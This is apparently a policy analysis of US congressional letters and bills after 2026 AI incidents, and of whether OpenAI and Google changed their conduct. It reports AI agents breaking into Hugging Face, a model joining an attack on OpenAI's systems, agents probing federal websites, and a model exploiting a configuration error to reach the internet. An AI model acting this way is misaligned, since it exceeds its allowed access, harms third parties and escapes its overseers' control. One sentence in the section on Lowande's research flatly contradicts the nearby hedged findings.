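Lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and before any of the letters about the break-in. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the act would let federal authorities halt AI models. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office supports the act by arguing that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. The Reuters report also describes a bill from six House members of both parties that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Such audits would address Casar's complaint about "hand-picked investigators" much better than another voluntary review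 could, although they would not necessarily cover how a company runs its tests.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill pending in the House. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that he wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, but no result is public.

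Two other proposals are more closely connected to the letters. A month after urging developers to halt work on advanced AI, Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor the House version. Hawley had asked Altman in his letter, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" On 29 September he announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes.

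Such a crime could be hard to prove. Ohm warned the subcommittee that hacking laws often depend on intent, and in the Hugging Face case no person seems to have intended the attack. He suggested strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain damage whether or not anyone was at fault. Hawley's plan, as he described it, would still require recklessness, so a victim would have to show that the company ignored a serious risk. OpenAI's account of what its staff saw on 27 June would be important evidence in such a case.

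None of these bills is known to have become law. In September LaCasse thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November elections. Ernst raised the strongest objection at Hawley's hearing, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His argument supports rules on containment and testing, which China might want for its own reasons, better than it supports the pause that Sanders wants.

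*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that by 25 November Sanders, Van Hollen and Brian Schatz were again calling on Congress to act. Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Like the whistleblower bill, these proposals will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

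## Whether companies changed their conduct because of the letters

OpenAI agreed to let the US government test its models five weeks after five senators wrote to it in July 2024. It published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident 16 days after Greg Casar and his colleagues demanded an explanation. The timing is weak evidence that the letters caused either action, because legislators rarely write until a lapse is in the news, and by then other people are pressing the company too.

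Before the senators wrote in 2024, OpenAI was already facing press reports about its exit agreements, an open letter from current and former staff, and a complaint to the SEC. In 2026 the pressure built faster. By 10 August, when House members wrote, Hugging Face's chief executive had publicly asked for the agents' traces, other AI executives had demanded details, and members of Congress had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Alabama issued a subpoena two weeks later, and a lawsuit followed in September. If OpenAI improved its practices that summer, it could have been responding to any of these or to the break-in itself.

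### Timing, content and credit

To judge whether a letter caused a change, it helps to ask whether the change came after the letter, whether the legislators had asked for it, and what reason the company or anyone inside it has given. The first question is the most useful, because a letter cannot have caused something the company had already done or promised. A change that came later and matches the request may still have another cause. The third question is the least useful, since most companies would rather appear responsible than admit they gave in to pressure.

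This test can miss cases where a company improves its conduct before any letter because it expects questions from Congress. *Evaluating Congressional Investigation Risk in Deal Diligence* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes companies as "more focused than ever" on what congressional inquiries could do to them. Covington sells advice to such companies and so benefits when they worry, but the general point is believable.

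The table applies the test to eight changes.

| Change | After the letter? | Had legislators asked for it? | Reason the company gave | Likely role of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its lifelong non-disparagement terms, May 2024 | No | Yes | None known | None |
| OpenAI agrees to government testing, August 2024 | Yes, but talks had begun | Yes, for its next model | None known | May have hurried it |
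| Google publishes safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, April to June 2025 | No | No, they asked about later reports | The model was at first experimental | None |
| Google publishes safety results at Gemini 3 Pro's launch and names testers, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, mostly | None known | Plausible contributor |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report, August 2026 | Yes, but promised in July | Partly | Its own review of the incident | Perhaps some details |
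| OpenAI extends monitoring and plans automatic shutdown, August 2026 | Monitoring no, shutdown plan yes | Only "guardrails" in general | The incident and Astra's abilities | Little |
| OpenAI's first pause in training, July to August 2026 | No | Yes, Sanders | The incident and Astra's abilities | None in starting it |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, Sanders | The need for more safeguards | Little |

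No company or insider has publicly credited a letter with any of the eight.

### Changes that had already begun

OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements is the easiest change to rule out as an effect of the letters. Axios reported on 4 June 2024 that Sam Altman had backtracked on the threat to employees' equity, and the senators did not write until 22 July. They obtained a written assurance about a policy OpenAI had already changed.

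OpenAI signed its testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute after five senators wrote to the company, but Jason Kwon of OpenAI told them only nine days after their letter that the talks were well advanced. Anthropic signed an agreement with the institute on the same day, although the senators had written only to OpenAI. The institute's own efforts therefore explain the agreement better than the letter does. The senators may still have made it awkward for OpenAI to let the talks drag on.

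Some observers linked OpenAI's first pause to Bernie Sanders, who urged the company in a letter on 10 August 2026 to halt its work on advanced AI and warned that Congress could intervene. Eight days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. TechSpot (2026) wondered how much "Sanders' threat" had influenced the decision. OpenAI has not given exact dates for the pause, so part of it may have come after his letter. But Altman had already said in a podcast published on 28 July that the company had "paused training". The House members quoted him in their own letter of 10 August, published by Rep. Casar's office, and asked which models he meant.

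OpenAI had also begun to tighten its monitoring before the letters. In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, it acknowledged that it needed stronger monitoring during internal testing. In early August Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 7 August, three days before the letters, OpenAI was moving its tests into isolated environments and monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. It added a further monitoring rule after determining that day that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

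OpenAI gave two reasons for all this work, the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, and mentioned no legislators. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a motive to give this account, but the dates support it on monitoring.

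It is less clear whether the letters influenced OpenAI's shutdown plan. OpenAI described fully autonomous shutdown as its eventual goal on 26 August, after the letters, and repeated this to Casar five days later. But the House members had asked only when OpenAI could have stopped the incident and whether it would commit to guardrails. The closest thing to a request for a shutdown system was the AI Kill Switch Act, which other lawmakers had proposed on 23 July. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. If Congress influenced the plan at all, it was more likely through the bill than the letters.

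### The technical report

OpenAI had promised its technical report by 24 July, more than two weeks before Casar wrote. Its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before, according to Fortune. The letters therefore cannot have prompted the report, but they might have influenced some of its contents.

The evidence on whether the letters changed companies' conduct is mostly discouraging. OpenAI gave a detailed timeline, which any incident report would need, but left out most of the awkward facts that the members had specifically asked for, such as the models' ratings under the Preparedness Framework.

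One possible exception is a disclosure by OpenAI. On 28 July the company had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. After the members asked about its forthcoming models, OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that a model from Astra's family had joined the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood could not have revealed this, because their review did not cover that attack. The members' question may have encouraged OpenAI to include the fact, but the company may equally have planned to name the models anyway.

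### The second pause

The second pause came six weeks after Sanders's letter, but OpenAI had more immediate reasons for it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, reported for the Associated Press that the company decided to halt training hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access that month. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The pause would therefore have started around 20 September, before the disclosure about federal websites, which fits Reuters' account better.

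Lawmakers may still have contributed. Condon mentioned pressure to slow down from lawmakers and technology experts, and noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. But OpenAI stopped only for days while it fixed a security problem, whereas Sanders wanted a halt to advanced development.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Six days later Casar and 19 colleagues asked Altman to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Unless they meant restrictions that remained after the restart, they were asking OpenAI to prolong a pause it had already ended.

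### Google's change of practice

Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 is the best candidate for a change that a letter helped bring about. Less than three months after the British letter, Google published a preview model's safety results at launch and named its outside testers, which was much of what the signatories had wanted.

Google may have had other motives. Journalists had criticised it since April 2025, so it had reasons to avoid a repeat even without the letter. Google also never publicly accepted the signatories' definition of deployment or gave them the timeline they wanted. An internal document or a former employee's account could show whether the letter influenced the company, but neither is public.

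### Information, commitments and conduct

A letter can lead a company to reveal something new, put a commitment on record, or change what it does. The evidence is best for commitments on record.

Kwon's 2024 reply put OpenAI's position on compute, exit agreements and government testing in writing, and other legislators used it. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan questioned Altman about the reply within days, and in 2026 Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the board committee that Kwon had cited. The reply also weakened the compute pledge by restating it more loosely, and the senators did not publicly object.

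New information has been scarcer. The clearest example came from Google, which did not answer Fortune's question about government testers in April 2025 but named its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro to TIME on the day the British letter came out. The signatories got no direct reply, but their letter seems to have made the question harder to avoid. Much of what OpenAI told Casar in 2026 was already on its website, but his office linked to both companies' replies in its press release, so anyone could compare them with the questions.

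Of the eight best-known changes in company conduct, only the Gemini 3 Pro launch passes the tests of timing and content and has no obvious competing cause close to the date. One plausible case in eight is weak evidence that letters change how companies behave, although a less visible change could have escaped notice.

### What political scientists have found

Researchers have mostly studied letters to federal agencies, where they can get the records. *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (Lowande 2018) used correspondence logs from 16 agencies to examine why individual members of Congress write. The logs covered about 50,000 contacts between 2007 and 2011, spanning the change from President Bush to President Obama. That change moved some agencies closer to a given member's politics and others further away. If members wrote mainly to attack ideological opponents, they should have contacted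 the more distant agencies more often.

Companies did not change their conduct because of the letters. Lowande's own summary, *Who polices the administrative state?* (LegBranch, 2018), puts the chance that a member contacted a given agency during a two-year Congress at about 36 percent. A typical increase in ideological distance, one standard deviation, had almost no effect on that chance, and his statistical range allowed for an increase of at most 0.7 percent. Members wrote more when they sat on the relevant committee or when a programme was performing badly.

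This finding concerns motives and may not apply to letters to AI companies. Lowande suspects that politics matters less in ordinary correspondence because few people see it, and offices that want attention have to send their letters to journalists. Casar published his letters with press releases, and all his co-signers were Democrats. But members of both parties signed the letters from Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez and from the senators who asked about model cards, so party politics cannot explain everything.

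*Legislators as Lobbyists* (Ritchie and You, 2019) compared legislators' direct contacts with the US Department of Labor to its decisions on trade and redistributive policy. It found that the contacts influenced those decisions, and that the department was more likely to reverse an earlier decision when legislators asked it to.

Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that oversight hearings had a significant effect on agency behaviour. He identified problems at agencies from inspector general reports, the Government Accountability Office's annual lists of management challenges, and newspaper editorials, according to *Feinstein on Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch* in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

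These results probably overstate what a letter can do to a private company. An agency depends on Congress for its budget and legal powers, and the Senate confirms its leaders, so an official who ignores a member may face consequences later. OpenAI doesn't depend on Congress in these ways, but it does risk a future law, the loss of government business or bad publicity. The requests also differ. The Labor Department could satisfy a member by reversing one decision, whereas OpenAI would have had to search a year of records to answer Casar's question about unauthorised actions, and then publish something embarrassing.

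Members of Congress with a complaint about a company often write to its regulator. *Legislator Advocacy on Behalf of Constituents and Corporate Donors* (Powell, Judge-Lord and Grimmer, 2021) analysed thousands of letters sent to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission over nearly two decades. It found frequent references to particular companies, including some that legislators wanted to help and others that constituents had complained about. No American regulator has comparable authority over AI models, so members who worry about OpenAI's tests write to the company directly.

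Nobody seems to have measured whether companies change their conduct after a legislator's letter. One obstacle is that Lowande could obtain agencies' logs through freedom of information requests, and companies do not have to release theirs. Research on other kinds of attention offers some clues:

- **Share prices.** Bianchi, Gomez Cram and Kung (2021), in *Using Social Media to Identify the Effects of Congressional Viewpoints*, found that a critical tweet from a member of Congress lowered the targeted company's share price within minutes. In another version of the study, Bianchi and colleagues reported that the effect lasted several days, during which analysts revised their forecasts of the company's cash flows. Members' words can therefore cost a listed company money. Google's parent is listed, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not when House members wrote to them in August 2026.
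- **Public relations.** In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang studied companies whose home-state senators chaired committees dealing with social responsibility issues. The companies issued more press releases about their good works, mostly about the less costly ones.
- **Testimony.** Fortune 500 companies that testified to Congress between 2004 and 2014 saw positive returns afterwards, according to University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*. Appearing before a committee may help a company more than it hurts, though companies with something to hide may be less willing to appear.

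Huang's finding seems the most relevant because it suggests that companies respond to political attention with visible, easy gestures. Explaining existing policies in a letter is much easier for a company than releasing logs. The comparison is loose, since the senators Huang studied chaired committees and most of the letter writers did not, but that difference would give AI companies even less reason to make difficult changes.

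### When nobody replies

Supporters of letters can argue that they have purposes other than getting a reply. Members also use them to get press coverage, find allies and prepare hearings and bills. Emily Loeb, a lawyer who represents companies in congressional investigations, said in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Client Risks Rise With Increased Congressional Probes* that with fewer chances to pass laws, members and committee chairs can bring about change by holding a hearing.

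The whistleblower bill is the best evidence for this argument, since Chuck Grassley and Brian Schatz sponsored it together less than a year after OpenAI gave each of them incomplete answers. In 2026, Josh Hawley announced a liability bill and held a hearing within three weeks of his letter to OpenAI. He could have held the hearing without writing first, so the letter deserves less credit there. Neither bill has become law.

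The opposite worry is that people will mistake letters for oversight and move on. Schatz and his colleagues could not check the answer they received on compute, and none of them is on record as pressing for the figures. OpenAI replied to Casar's first letter, but no reply to his second or third is public. A company that misses a deadline without consequence has less reason to meet the next one.

This does harm only if the letter takes the place of something stronger. That is hard to argue about Casar, Sanders or Blumenthal, who lack the votes to compel an answer and who also sponsor bills. The charge is more serious against members who run committees or subcommittees, such as Ogles and Hawley. Hawley's deadline passed on 1 October, and by early December he had not publicly sought a subpoena.
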